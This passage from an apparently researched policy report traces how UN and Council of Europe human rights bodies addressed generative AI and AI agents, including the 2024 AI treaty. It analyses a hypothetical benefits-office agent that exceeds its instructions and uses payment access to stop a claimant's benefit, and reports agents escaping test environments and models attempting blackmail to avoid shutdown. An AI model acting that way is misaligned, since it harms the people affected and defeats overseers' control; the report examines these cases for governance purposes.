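Türk was more urgent, saying that governments and companies had no time to waste and comparing AI with climate change, on which he thought the world had waited too long. He noted the rapid progress of generative AI and the public's immediate access to ChatGPT. But his examples of harm that AI was already causing were facial recognition in public places and software that predicts crime, both of which had appeared in the 2021 report.

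He contrasted two ways of regulating AI. In the first, companies largely assess and manage the risks of their own products. He said this left gaps in the rules and gave companies a great deal of responsibility, which some people and the companies themselves considered too much. In the second, which he preferred, human rights guide every stage from choosing data to using the finished system. He repeated OHCHR's 2021 proposal to ban or suspend AI that cannot comply with human rights law, although that proposal works poorly for general-purpose models.

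Türk wanted regulators to start with the people AI harms or is likely to harm. Including people it is likely to harm makes forecasts part of human rights policy, though he did not explain how regulators should identify them. He also suggested an international advisory body for especially risky technologies. AUDRi, an alliance for digital rights, welcomed the speech in its *Statement in Support of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) and called for a global agreement on AI under the UN.

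### How B-Tech classified the harms

B-Tech had prepared its papers over six months of research and consultation. In September 2023 it published a statement of its approach, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech calls for rights-respecting governance and responsible business conduct surrounding artificial intelligence* (2023) reproduces in part. B-Tech relied on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies should look for harm their business may do to people's rights, prevent it where they can, and help put it right. B-Tech asked companies to consider the full range of human rights because generative AI has so many applications. The developer of a language model can't start with a short list of concerns, such as discrimination and privacy for a hiring tool.

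One of the November papers is a taxonomy that sorts harms by the human right they affect, and one misuse of a model can fall under several headings. Someone who makes a fake sexual image of a colleague, for instance, violates her privacy and may cause her psychological harm. Large numbers of invented news stories affect people's access to information and their right to take part in public affairs. Other headings include discrimination, property, work, culture and the rights of children.

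B-Tech wrote in its taxonomy that generative AI changes the extent of risks already associated with digital products, and that some of its features create new kinds of risk. But it placed all of these risks under existing rights. A model that invents a criminal conviction for a real person uses a new means to damage that person's reputation, which the law already protected.

B-Tech's account of responsibility placed more weight on the foundation model. It described a generative AI "value chain" of companies that supply data and other resources, companies that develop and adapt models, and organisations that use them. It argued that thorough due diligence by the developers of advanced foundation models would help everyone further along the chain manage risk.

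This partly solves the problem of the city whose staff start asking a language model which housing applicants are most deserving. The developer can test the model for bias before selling it, and the city can find out what its staff use it for. But the city still needs the developer's test results, and the Guiding Principles cannot force the developer to share them because they are not binding on companies. A UN University working paper, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, proposed international governance of foundation models themselves, such as GPT-4, because so many applications depend on them.

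Türk opened B-Tech's summit on generative AI in Geneva on 30 November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Joins Panel on Applying Human Rights to Gen AI* (2024) describes a meeting of companies, governments, researchers, campaigners and investors. Digital Watch's *UN High Commissioner urges human rights-centric approach to mitigate risks in AI* summarises a speech on generative AI in which Türk complained that the technology was developing without a clear safety framework and that liability for harm was uncertain.

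Sorting harms by the human right they affect requires no forecast of what AI will be able to do, since almost any capability that hurts people will affect some right. But companies cannot learn from a list of rights how likely a harm is or when it might occur. They can still set priorities by severity. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should begin with the most severe, judged by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to reverse. If the risk of human extinction is credible, it would come first by all three measures.

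### The dispute over extinction warnings

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and ...". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers whose work made modern AI possible.

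Many human rights organisations thought these warnings drew attention to the wrong problem. In October, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and Britain's Trades Union Congress, wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak before his AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They complained that the summit focused on remote "existential risks" and excluded the workers and communities AI affected most. As examples of present harm, they cited people being fired by an algorithm, refused a fair loan because of their postcode, or subjected to biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing.

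The diversion argument assumes that political attention is scarce. A minister who spends two days on hypothetical future systems has less time for software that is already cutting off people's benefits. ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International had made the same complaint about general AI in 2018. In 2023 they could point to government meetings as well as films and newspaper articles.

The signatories also objected that the companies building the most advanced systems wanted to shape the rules for those systems. Warnings of extinction can help these companies by making their products sound extraordinarily powerful, by shifting discussion from what the companies are doing now to what a machine might do later, and by leading to licensing rules that only large companies can afford. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate two weeks before he signed the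 extinction statement. Türk did not discuss extinction in July, but he shared the concern about the AI industry's influence and warned governments not to let it persuade them that self-regulation was enough.

This is a good reason to keep companies from writing the rules, but it doesn't justify dismissing the warning, which may be true even if it benefits the people who repeat it. Not all of them had a product to sell. Bengio worked at a university, and Hinton had left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

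Supporters of the extinction statement denied that anyone had to choose between addressing present harms and extinction risk. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to consider nothing else. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in June 2023 that the world had to take the warnings of an existential threat seriously. The following month, *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, mentioned scientists who ranked uncontrolled AI alongside climate change and nuclear war. It presented human rights as necessary to AI's future.

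The case for addressing both kinds of harm is strongest where the same measure helps with both. Independent testers with access to a model can check whether it is racially biased and whether it would help someone make weapons. Mandatory incident reports can reveal wrongful arrests as well as systems that escaped their operators' control. But some measures help with only one kind of harm. A licence requirement for models trained with enormous computing power would not have applied to Australia's robo-debt scheme, which needed very little. Governments that want to protect people from both therefore need some rules for powerful models and others for particular uses, however simple the software.

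The Bletchley summit only partly supports the fear of diversion. Its agenda concentrated on the most advanced models, but the declaration that governments signed there also refers to human rights, bias and privacy. Mentioning those subjects in a declaration is easy, however, and does not show that governments spent equal effort on them.

### An experiment on diversion

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the argument in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis after seeing the results. The study was published in the journal PNAS in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

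Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, such as discrimination or misinformation, or described its benefits. The researchers then measured how much participants worried about different risks. If headlines about catastrophe distract people from immediate harms, participants who saw them should have become less worried about those harms.

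The catastrophe headlines increased participants' concern about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about immediate ones. Participants were still much more worried about immediate harms than existential risks. This is good evidence against the claim that a few alarming stories make the public indifferent to discrimination or surveillance.

The experiment provides less evidence about the complaint in the letter to Sunak, because readers can worry about two dangers at once, while governments must divide limited summit time and research money between them. Testing the complaint would require comparing the time and money governments gave to present harms before and after they took up extinction. The experiment also cannot show what years of such headlines would do, or whether the warnings helped companies get the rules they wanted.

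### The 2024 reports

The Council had asked OHCHR to map the UN's existing human rights work on digital technology, so the mapping report necessarily covered earlier work. It grouped AI with surveillance and mass data collection under one of seven themes. According to the Geneva Centre for Human Rights Advancement and Global Dialogue, OHCHR found three main gaps: poor coordination among UN bodies, documents scattered across several databases, and a lack of detailed advice for particular situations.

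The lack of advice is the problem most directly tied to the pace of change. A government drafting a law on chatbots had no clear way to ask the UN how to protect human rights in it. OHCHR proposed a service to answer such requests, which, with enough staff, could respond to a new kind of model without waiting for the Council to commission a report. The mapping report took a year from request to presentation. Its official version is dated 20 August 2024, seven weeks after states debated it, according to the title page reproduced in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 HRC Study Guide* (2025).

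Fifty-three delegations spoke in the debate. The Geneva Centre's four-page summary records concern about misinformation, discrimination and unequal access to technology, and Costa Rica's call for a moratorium on spyware. Although ChatGPT had been released nineteen months earlier, the summary does not mention generative AI.

The Secretary-General's advisory body had a wider remit and took a different view of AI. Its members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Abeba Birhane, a researcher known for her work on bias in training data. The body described AI as a general-purpose technology that was fast, opaque and autonomous. It wrote that nobody understood AI's inner workings well enough "to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution". Kaye had written in 2018 that people always determine how AI's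 outputs are used.

The members called compiling a permanent, complete list of AI risks "a fool's errand". They proposed asking instead who is vulnerable and who should answer for the harm. They also commissioned a survey. From 13 to 25 May 2024, the UN technology envoy's office asked 348 experts in 68 countries how concerned they were that various harms would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months.

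| Harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| False information and impersonation | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and others | 72% |
| Discrimination | 67% |
| Harm to workers, including unemployment | 52% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, excluding weapons | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

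Overall, 71 per cent of the experts were concerned or very concerned that harm from AI would grow. Seventy-four per cent expected technical progress to accelerate, and 89 per cent expected faster adoption. Among those who trained or developed AI, 71 per cent expected technical progress to accelerate, compared with 76 per cent of the others.

Systems acting autonomously ranked near the bottom of the list. Among the experts who were very concerned about unintended harm, one in six named agentic systems as a trend that could have surprising or significant effects by 2025. That was probably only about a dozen people, since 16 per cent of all respondents were very concerned about autonomous actions and 11 per cent about interactions among systems.

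The survey measured experts' concern, not their estimates of probability, and an expert may be very concerned about an unlikely harm because it would be so serious. Events therefore cannot show whether the 42 per cent were right. The UN drew the experts largely from its own networks and sent extra invitations to improve regional balance. Still, the survey was an advance on the human rights reports of 2018, which had relied on an essay and a White House report for their statements about AGI.

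Experts from outside the Western group of states were more concerned about unintended autonomous actions than Western experts were, with average ratings of 3.28 and 2.95 on a scale from 1 to 5. This was one of the widest regional gaps in the survey, and it gives some reason to doubt that loss of control is mainly a concern in rich countries. Both groups were more worried about false information and armed conflict, and the question did not mention extinction.

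Some human rights organisations had already asked the advisory body to look ahead. In *AI Global Governance*, written for Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) compared 17 existing and proposed institutions. They advised the UN to prioritise scientific research, risk monitoring and coordination, where agreement seemed most likely. They also wanted the UN to assess the human rights effects of any new AI institution before creating it.

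The advisory body recommended a scientific panel, which the General Assembly created in 2025, but did not recommend an international AI agency for the time being. Its members warned that states might respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge. They suggested that states might reconsider an agency if developers seemed likely to build uncontrollable systems, if nobody could trace a system to a responsible person, company or state, or if AI showed signs of superintelligence. They saw no such signs in 2024. They gave no test for recognising an uncontrollable system, so governments could disagree about whether developers were likely to build one.

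In September 2026, Türk warned that advanced AI could pose an existential risk and called for global safeguards, independent checks and agreed limits (Katanich, 2026, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*). He had already called for independent oversight in 2023, when his examples were facial recognition and crime prediction.

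## The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe negotiated the Framework Convention, a binding treaty on AI, while UN bodies were publishing advice on generative AI. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, and the first governments signed it that September. The technology changed while negotiators wrote the rules, as they published their first draft five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and finished almost eighteen months after.

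A framework convention sets broad principles and leaves states wide discretion over how to apply them. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces this choice to the 2020 feasibility study and gives three reasons for it: detailed duties might have been premature, more states would agree to be bound by a framework, and rigid rules might have obstructed innovation. Calling detailed duties premature implies that AI's capabilities will soon change.

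### From the first draft to the final text

The member states negotiated the treaty with the European Union and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The negotiating committee published four drafts but kept its drafting sessions and the positions of individual states confidential.

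| Date | Text | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Zero draft | Direct duties for companies, rights for individuals, and bans on systems with unacceptable risks |
| February 2023 | Revised zero draft | Largely the same, but national supervisors lose the power to ban systems |
| July 2023 | Consolidated working draft | No direct duties for companies and no specific rights for individuals |
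| December 2023 | Draft for the final reading | A new reference to identifying AI-generated content |
| May 2024 | Adopted treaty | Broad duties for states |

The first two drafts gave people the right to see relevant records, to have a human review a decision, and to know when they were dealing with an AI system. The zero draft also required public bodies to have a legal basis for using AI and to consider beforehand whether its use was necessary and proportionate. By July 2023 negotiators had removed all of this.

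The reasons are hard to establish because the talks were secret. Stoyanova reports the view that states from outside the Council of Europe, such as the United States, diluted the safeguards, but finds that individual states' roles are hard to document. Germany later wrote, in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of comments* (2025) on a draft handbook, that many negotiating parties outside the European Union rejected the "high-risk" category in the EU's AI Act. That may help explain why the treaty doesn't sort systems by risk.

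The definition of AI changed too. The revised zero draft defined an AI system as an algorithmic system that uses statistical or other mathematical methods to perform functions associated with human intelligence, and that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers. It listed text and image generation among those functions, but a chatbot that writes a story does not obviously assist or replace a decision-maker's judgement.

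For the final text, negotiators borrowed a definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, had revised on 8 November 2023. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions". Systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

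The word "content" brings generative AI under the treaty's definition. Generative AI fitted poorly into Mijatović's 2019 definition of AI as something that recommends, predicts or decides. The reference to implicit objectives helps the treaty's definition cover agents, which choose intermediate goals that nobody has written down. The OECD's 2019 definition covered only objectives that people defined.

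Negotiators also responded to generative AI by asking for ways to identify AI-generated content, and the explanatory report suggests labels and watermarks. But they weakened the treaty on chatbots by dropping people's right to know that they were interacting with an AI system. The final Article 15 only requires states to "seek to ensure" that people are notified, "as appropriate for the context".

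The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sorts systems by risk and sets detailed duties for the companies that make and use them. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, but legislators added some during negotiation. The Council of Europe relied on a broad definition of AI and wrote no separate rules for such models.

### What the treaty requires

The treaty places duties on states, which then have to make rules for public bodies and companies. States must ensure that "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems respect seven principles, including transparency, accountability, reliability and human dignity. The lifecycle runs from design to retirement and includes building a model, adapting an existing one, testing, supply and daily operation. It may start again when a system or its intended use changes substantially.

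The drafters called this one way of making the treaty "future proof". They also acknowledged that AI brings challenges "not yet foreseeable at the time of drafting". This is a more cautious assumption than Kaye made in 2018, when he expected further advances in narrow AI.

A company's work on a foundation model counts as part of an AI system's lifecycle. Research on a system that nobody can use yet is exempt from the treaty, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once the company releases the system, the system's design and development should in principle comply with it too.

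Article 16 requires states to adopt or keep measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of a system's context and intended use, and the severity and likelihood of harm. They must apply repeatedly throughout the system's life and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, states must also require tests before first use and after any significant modification.

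Article 16 also requires each state to assess whether some uses of AI call for a ban or a moratorium. It names no such use, and a state that considers the question seriously can comply without banning anything.

**Private companies.** A state must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures", which may include voluntary ones. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway has chosen to apply the obligations and Ukraine to take other measures, while the European Union will apply the obligations through its AI Act. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart because the treaty leaves states so much freedom under either.

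**National security.** States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, whoever carries them out, and the treaty does not cover national defence. Security work must still comply with other international law. An early draft of the handbook listed national security as simply exempt, and Czechia warned in the same compilation that readers might think authorities had "a free hand in this field".

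The national security exclusion depends on the purpose of an activity, not the software, which suits general-purpose models. The treaty applies when a benefits office uses a model to read claims, but need not apply when an intelligence service uses the same model to look for foreign spies. Ordinary police work is covered as long as national security is not at stake.

States that join the treaty will meet in a Conference of the Parties to discuss problems, exchange information about new technology, recommend interpretations and consider amendments. Each state must report to the Conference within two years of joining. The Conference could help keep the treaty current as AI changes, for instance by recommending that states treat an update to the underlying model as a "significant modification" that requires new tests. The Conference cannot decide complaints from individuals, and an amendment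 takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

### A benefits office and its agent

Suppose the treaty is in force and a city's benefits office uses an AI agent that a software supplier built on another company's foundation model. The office tells the agent to read each claimant's file, work out which documents are missing and write to the claimant to ask for them. The agent misreads a bank statement in one woman's file and concludes that she has hidden savings. It then uses its access to the payment system to stop her housing benefit, although nobody had told it to stop payments.

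The agent is clearly an AI system under the treaty, because it inferred what to do from a file and its decision changed a payment. Any of three organisations might have found the danger in advance.

| Organisation | What it was best placed to assess | Why the treaty applies | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits office | What the agent could do to claimants with the access it had | It is a public authority | Whether an assessment must cover actions outside the intended use |
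| Agent supplier | Whether the agent keeps to its instructions | It probably acts on a public authority's behalf | How it shares liability with the office and the developer |
| Model developer | How often the model exceeds instructions in general | Its state must address the risks, by means of the state's choosing | Whether it must share test results or announce updates |

Article 16 addresses states, so it doesn't specify which of them should have carried out the assessment. A government would probably require one from the office, which runs the agent and knows the claimants. But an assessor who looked only at the intended use would have seen a tool for writing letters and rated it low risk. A more careful assessor would have asked why such a tool could stop payments. The treaty's reference to potential impacts supports asking this, but nothing in the treaty explicitly requires it.

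The developer sells its model to thousands of customers and acts on behalf of none of them, so its duties depend on the country. In Norway, the treaty's obligations would apply to the developer once the country had ratified the treaty. In Ukraine, its duties would depend on what the government considered appropriate. If the developer had updated the model a week before the mistake, the office might have needed to test the agent again. But the treaty does not define a "significant modification" or require the developer to tell the office about one.

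The state is responsible under international law for what the office does. Stoyanova concludes that public authorities bear ultimate responsibility when they delegate tasks to companies that use AI. The office cannot escape responsibility by showing that the agent exceeded its instructions, because Article 9 covers harm from operating a system whether or not the system followed them. The treaty leaves national law to determine how the office, the supplier and the developer share the cost, a gap also left by the Parliamentary Assembly's 2017 recommendation.

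The woman has a right to a remedy, but she may have trouble using it. Under Article 14, states must ensure that people have enough information to contest a decision that AI made or substantially informed. But the duty to keep that information covers only systems with the potential to "significantly affect human rights", and an office that thought it had bought a letter-writing tool may not have kept that information. The rule on notice covers people who interact with an AI system, so it might apply to a letter from the agent but probably not to a payment that fails to arrive. As Stoyanova points out, a person who doesn't know that an AI system was involved cannot easily challenge its use.

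Explaining the mistake is harder still. The explanatory report suggests giving people a list of the factors that a system considers, much as Andersen did in 2018. Such a list would not explain why an agent whose job was to write letters stopped a payment, and the report acknowledges that even designers often cannot trace exactly how a system reached a result. The woman can get her money back without that explanation because the bank statement proves the mistake, but the office needs it to prevent the agent from doing the same to someone else.

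If the office refuses to correct the mistake, the woman can go to a national court. The treaty creates no court, but she may eventually be able to complain to the European Court of Human Rights under the older European Convention on Human Rights.

### Guidance on assessing risk

Guidance could supply some of the missing detail. The Council of Europe has developed a method called HUDERIA for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Organisations that use it analyse a system's context, consult the people the system may affect, assess the likely impacts and plan how to reduce them. Companies and public bodies can use the method voluntarily. It has no legal effect, and the Council of Europe does not intend it as an aid to interpreting the treaty.

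The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2025) provides questions for analysing an AI system's context, such as how many people the system could affect, for how long, and whether those people are in a vulnerable situation. Assessors also consider whether another approach would meet the need with less risk than AI.

The benefits office would give mixed answers to the guidance's questions. It might answer that the system will not play a significant role in a high-impact setting "in light of its intended purpose", because the agent only writes letters. But it would have to acknowledge that many claimants are vulnerable. For an agent in 2026, it would often also have to answer that developers have not used well-understood methods to validate the design for a similar purpose. In that case, the guidance recommends extra precautions, such as closer human oversight, independent review or a supervised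 pilot.

A pilot would help only if it were large enough. If the agent wrongly stopped a payment in one of every thousand files, a 300-file pilot would miss the problem about three times in four. Removing the agent's access to the payment system would be cheaper and more reliable.

The examples in the questions about how an organisation will apply a system include predictive policing, a tool that decides who is eligible for benefits, and a chatbot for survivors of domestic violence. Apart from software that moves a surgical robot, the systems score, sort, recommend or answer, and none is an agent that carries out a long task through other software. The guidance also covers "unintended uses", which seems to mean people using a system for the wrong purpose. On that reading, it would not cover the benefits office case, where staff used the agent for the right purpose and it did something they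 had not intended.

The Council of Europe published its *Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026 for officials who may know little about either subject. It covers eight areas of government work, including courts, policing, welfare and employment. The drafting group met five times between September 2024 and October 2025, according to the Council of Europe's page on the handbook.

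The handbook defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement once people have delegated autonomy to it. It adds that some systems can produce outputs without specific human instructions, and that decisions are the most autonomous kind of output. This describes the benefits agent fairly well. However, the chapter on technical concepts has no entry for agents or foundation models, although developers were already selling agents such as Claude Code when the group held its last meeting.

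The handbook's most useful advice for agents is that systems which may affect human rights should keep complete, tamper-proof logs of all their decisions and actions. With such a log, the benefits office could find the step at which its agent stopped the payment and check whether the agent had done the same to other claimants. The office might still be unable to tell from the log why the agent stopped the payment.

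Comments from early 2025 show that the drafting group planned to end an early version of the handbook with "reflections on emerging challenges in AI governance". The published handbook has no such chapter, which would have been the obvious place to discuss agents.

### Was the broad wording a success?

On a favourable reading, the negotiators solved the problem in the human rights reports of 2018. They began work before ChatGPT was released, yet their treaty covers the AI agents of 2026 without amendment. It is not limited to AI that performs a single task or leaves the final decision to a person.

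Stoyanova adds that a treaty without risk categories does not necessarily offer weaker protection. Under the EU's AI Act, a system used in a sensitive area can avoid the "high-risk" label if it performs only a "narrow procedural task" or prepares an assessment for someone else. The supplier of the benefits agent might claim this exemption for a tool that writes reminders, whereas the treaty has no such label to avoid. Stoyanova also thinks the treaty's principles could guide the development of human rights law on AI.

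On a less favourable reading, the treaty covers almost everything because it leaves most questions open. A state may "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can decide that its existing laws are enough. The treaty proposed in the feasibility study was meant to spell out what human rights require when someone uses AI, and Stoyanova argues that the final text fails to do so. She also criticises the word "significantly" in the articles on remedies and safeguards. Human rights law normally requires a remedy for minor violations too, and the treaty does not specify who decides whether harm is significant.

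The favourable reading is right about the treaty's scope, because a text that described the chatbots of 2023 in detail would have fitted agents badly. But the need to keep up with technology does not explain why negotiators removed the rights to see records, to have a human review a decision and to know about the use of AI. All three would have helped the woman who lost her housing benefit, and none depends on a forecast of what AI can do. A right to human review also works better than a duty to check every decision as automation grows, because officials have to review only the decisions that people challenge.

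A better argument for the removals is that a less demanding treaty might attract more states. Readers can judge from the list of ratifications whether it has done so.

### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty is not yet in force. According to the Council of Europe, five signatories must ratify it first, including at least three of its member states. By late November 2026 only two had ratified it. The European Union, which is not a member state, did so on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe treaty office's monthly list, *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). On 28 October, Bosnia and Herzegovina became the first member state to ratify, according to the October list. The November list shows no further ratifications.

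Some trade sites have misreported the treaty's status. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) was updated in August 2025 to say that the treaty would enter into force that November, after ratification by countries including the United Kingdom, France and Norway. None of the three had ratified it, and France has not signed it separately from the European Union.

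The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026. Fifteen are Council of Europe member states, none of which belongs to the European Union. Three more signatories must ratify the treaty, at least two of them member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so three ratifications in December 2026 would bring it into force on 1 April 2027 at the earliest.

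The treaty's less demanding text has not yet attracted many states. Of the eleven states from outside the Council of Europe that joined the negotiations, five have signed the treaty and none has ratified it. Until the treaty enters into force, the Conference of the Parties cannot recommend how states should apply it to AI agents.

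## Responses to AI agents, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 OpenAI began selling Operator, an agent that used a web browser on a customer's behalf. Four months later Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, brought together twelve experts to discuss new kinds of AI. His office summarized their discussion in *The Human Line* (2025), published that October. It appears to be the first text from a European or UN human rights institution that both defines AI agents and names risks specific to them.

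In February 2026 the office published a second summary, this one of talks with campaigning organisations, which mentions agents only briefly. Türk discussed the behaviour of agents in September 2026, almost twenty months after Operator's release, in a few sentences of a half-hour speech. By comparison, OHCHR's B-Tech project took twelve months to respond to ChatGPT and then produced three papers.

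### The Commissioner's two consultations

The experts came from universities, the European Union's Fundamental Rights Agency, Microsoft, the World Economic Forum and the Vatican, among others. They thought that generative AI had shifted attention "from the automation of tasks to the autonomy of machines". They defined agents as autonomous systems that sense and act upon their environment to achieve goals. They warned that agents with little or no oversight could do serious social harm, and were particularly worried about military and security work. They had also noticed that people who supervise military AI sometimes trust it more than their own judgement, a new form of Heyns's concern about powerless supervisors.

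The group also discussed AGI. It considered loss of human control, widespread AI-enabled hacking and the concentration of power the most notable risks, and wanted more research on such risks and how to reduce them. But it concluded that European law was already "sufficiently robust" to deal with any technology that could count as AGI.

The experts had little basis for deciding that existing rules would be enough for AGI, since they called it vaguely defined and thought research on its risks was lacking. They also asked for new liability rules for harm from general-purpose AI, which suggests they saw at least one gap. They may have meant only that European law would apply to AGI without amendment. That is probably true of the Framework Convention, which defines AI broadly, but the treaty was not in force when they met and still isn't.

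The experts took loss of control seriously but dismissed its worst possible result, writing that fears of extinction distract from "the real challenges". Many people who fear extinction expect loss of control to cause it. The experts added that individuals "will always play a role in technological development", much as Kaye had written in 2018 that people always determine how AI's outputs are used. The experts' statement is true of agents, because somebody has to build and start them, but people's role can be very small.

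Eight campaigning organisations took part in the second consultation, in November 2025. They included Access Now and ARTICLE 19, which had both called AGI distant in 2018. The summary, *Governing Generative AI* (2026), deals mostly with disinformation, children, personal data, environmental damage and the enforcement of European Union law. Its most useful point about agents is that an assistant built into existing software can gain access to confidential data without the user's explicit permission, and that a routine update can install it without the user noticing. This risk will probably grow, because an agent that books travel or answers email needs access to accounts that a chatbot does not need.

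The campaigners were less satisfied with European law than the experts had been. They complained of weak enforcement, underfunded supervisory authorities, and the lack of a clear legal basis for outside researchers to investigate how organisations use AI. Both summaries are a chair's account of a discussion and do not commit O'Flaherty to these views. The second includes an explicit disclaimer.

### Buying agents and talking to them

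In June 2025 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights reported to the Human Rights Council on how states buy and use AI. According to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*, the group asked states and businesses to follow the UN Guiding Principles and noted that states were increasingly replacing voluntary guidelines with binding law.

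Procurement is a good place to control an agent because the buyer can set conditions before the agent acts. The benefits office whose agent wrongly stopped a woman's payment could have used its contract to bar the agent from the payment system. It could also have required the supplier to log the agent's actions and announce every change to the underlying model. The Framework Convention leaves all three matters open. A contract cannot help if staff use a free agent that the office never bought. Officials can now seek advice from OHCHR's Helpdesk on Business and Human Rights, which Türk announced in November 2025 (UN News, 2025).

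Irene Khan, who holds Kaye's former mandate on freedom of expression, presented a report on governing "the digital sphere" to the Council on 17 June 2026. According to GICJ (2026), a summary by a Geneva human rights organisation, the debate was about how digital technology and AI affect free expression and access to information. On 18 June, OHCHR published a study of states' duties throughout an AI system's life (summarised in University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, 2026).

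The same agent falls under Khan's mandate when it searches, writes or filters for someone, under that of the rapporteur on extreme poverty when it stops a benefit payment, and under the Working Group's when it buys goods for a ministry. The division of mandates that separated weapons from welfare software in the 2010s therefore fits general-purpose agents even less well. The experts also have fewer resources to work around this division. ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), a joint assessment by human rights organisations, reports that cuts caused by the UN's financial crisis have affected about one in four thematic mandates.

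### Türk in February and in September

In *UN rights chief*, Sharma (2026) interviewed Türk for UN News at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Sharma asked for the biggest human rights risks from AI's rapid expansion "today", and Türk named "a huge issue of inequity" and then "the issue of bias and discrimination". He said developers will build in unconscious bias if only men develop AI or if the data come from only one part of the world.

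On 7 September Türk told the Human Rights Council that he agreed with people in the industry who feared that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". In his view, a system is "too powerful" if it breaks out of a test environment or uses blackmail to stop its developers from switching it off. He called for "cast iron guarantees" of safety. At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines. He also asked for independent verification and closer cooperation on security among companies.

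According to Katanich and The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026), several companies had by then disclosed that agents had got out of their test environments, in one case reaching another company's servers, and that models had attempted blackmail in safety evaluations.

These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot always contain their own systems, but much weaker evidence about extinction, and Türk did not explain how a failure in a test might lead to it. His spokeswoman made a more limited claim in Farge's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. She said that failures of powerful AI systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, which would be very serious but far short of extinction.

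Türk had already spoken about loss of control in February. He told Sharma that AI developers often had only superficial knowledge of fundamental principles, which reminded him of Frankenstein's monster: "you develop something that you don't control anymore". His example was Myanmar, where people had spread hatred of the Rohingya minority on social media. He also feared wars "no longer controlled by humans". In the Myanmar example, the makers lost control of a product because of how people used it, whereas in September he was talking about systems that evade their makers by their own actions.

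Türk seems to have added this second danger during the summer. On 7 July he was still speaking about mass surveillance, disinformation, bias and harm to children, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's report *BM Komiseri Türk, yapay zekanın insanlara hizmet etmesini sağlamayı görev edindiklerini söyledi*. The breach of another company's servers became public later that month, and his spokeswoman cited it in September as a sign that AI capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. This suggests Türk was responding to an event rather than a forecast, although experts had warned of loss of control for years.

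He kept his earlier concerns, and the September speech also covered AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment. All year he made nearly the same demand, that companies should have to test AI as thoroughly as other manufacturers test their products. He compared AI with medicines in February and July, and in November with a bottle of milk, which cannot reach a shop without several layers of testing.

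Türk also made his most original argument in the November speech, at a summit in Geneva. Ayobami (2026), in *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*, quotes him as asking, about the chances that AI will cause civilisation to collapse, "who decides what chances we take?" Türk noted that five companies owned more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. His question matters whether the probability of collapse is 1 per cent or 20, because either way a few companies are exposing everyone else to a danger they have not consented to. Human rights institutions can therefore contribute even if they have no expertise in estimating the probability.

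### From limits on uses to limits on capabilities

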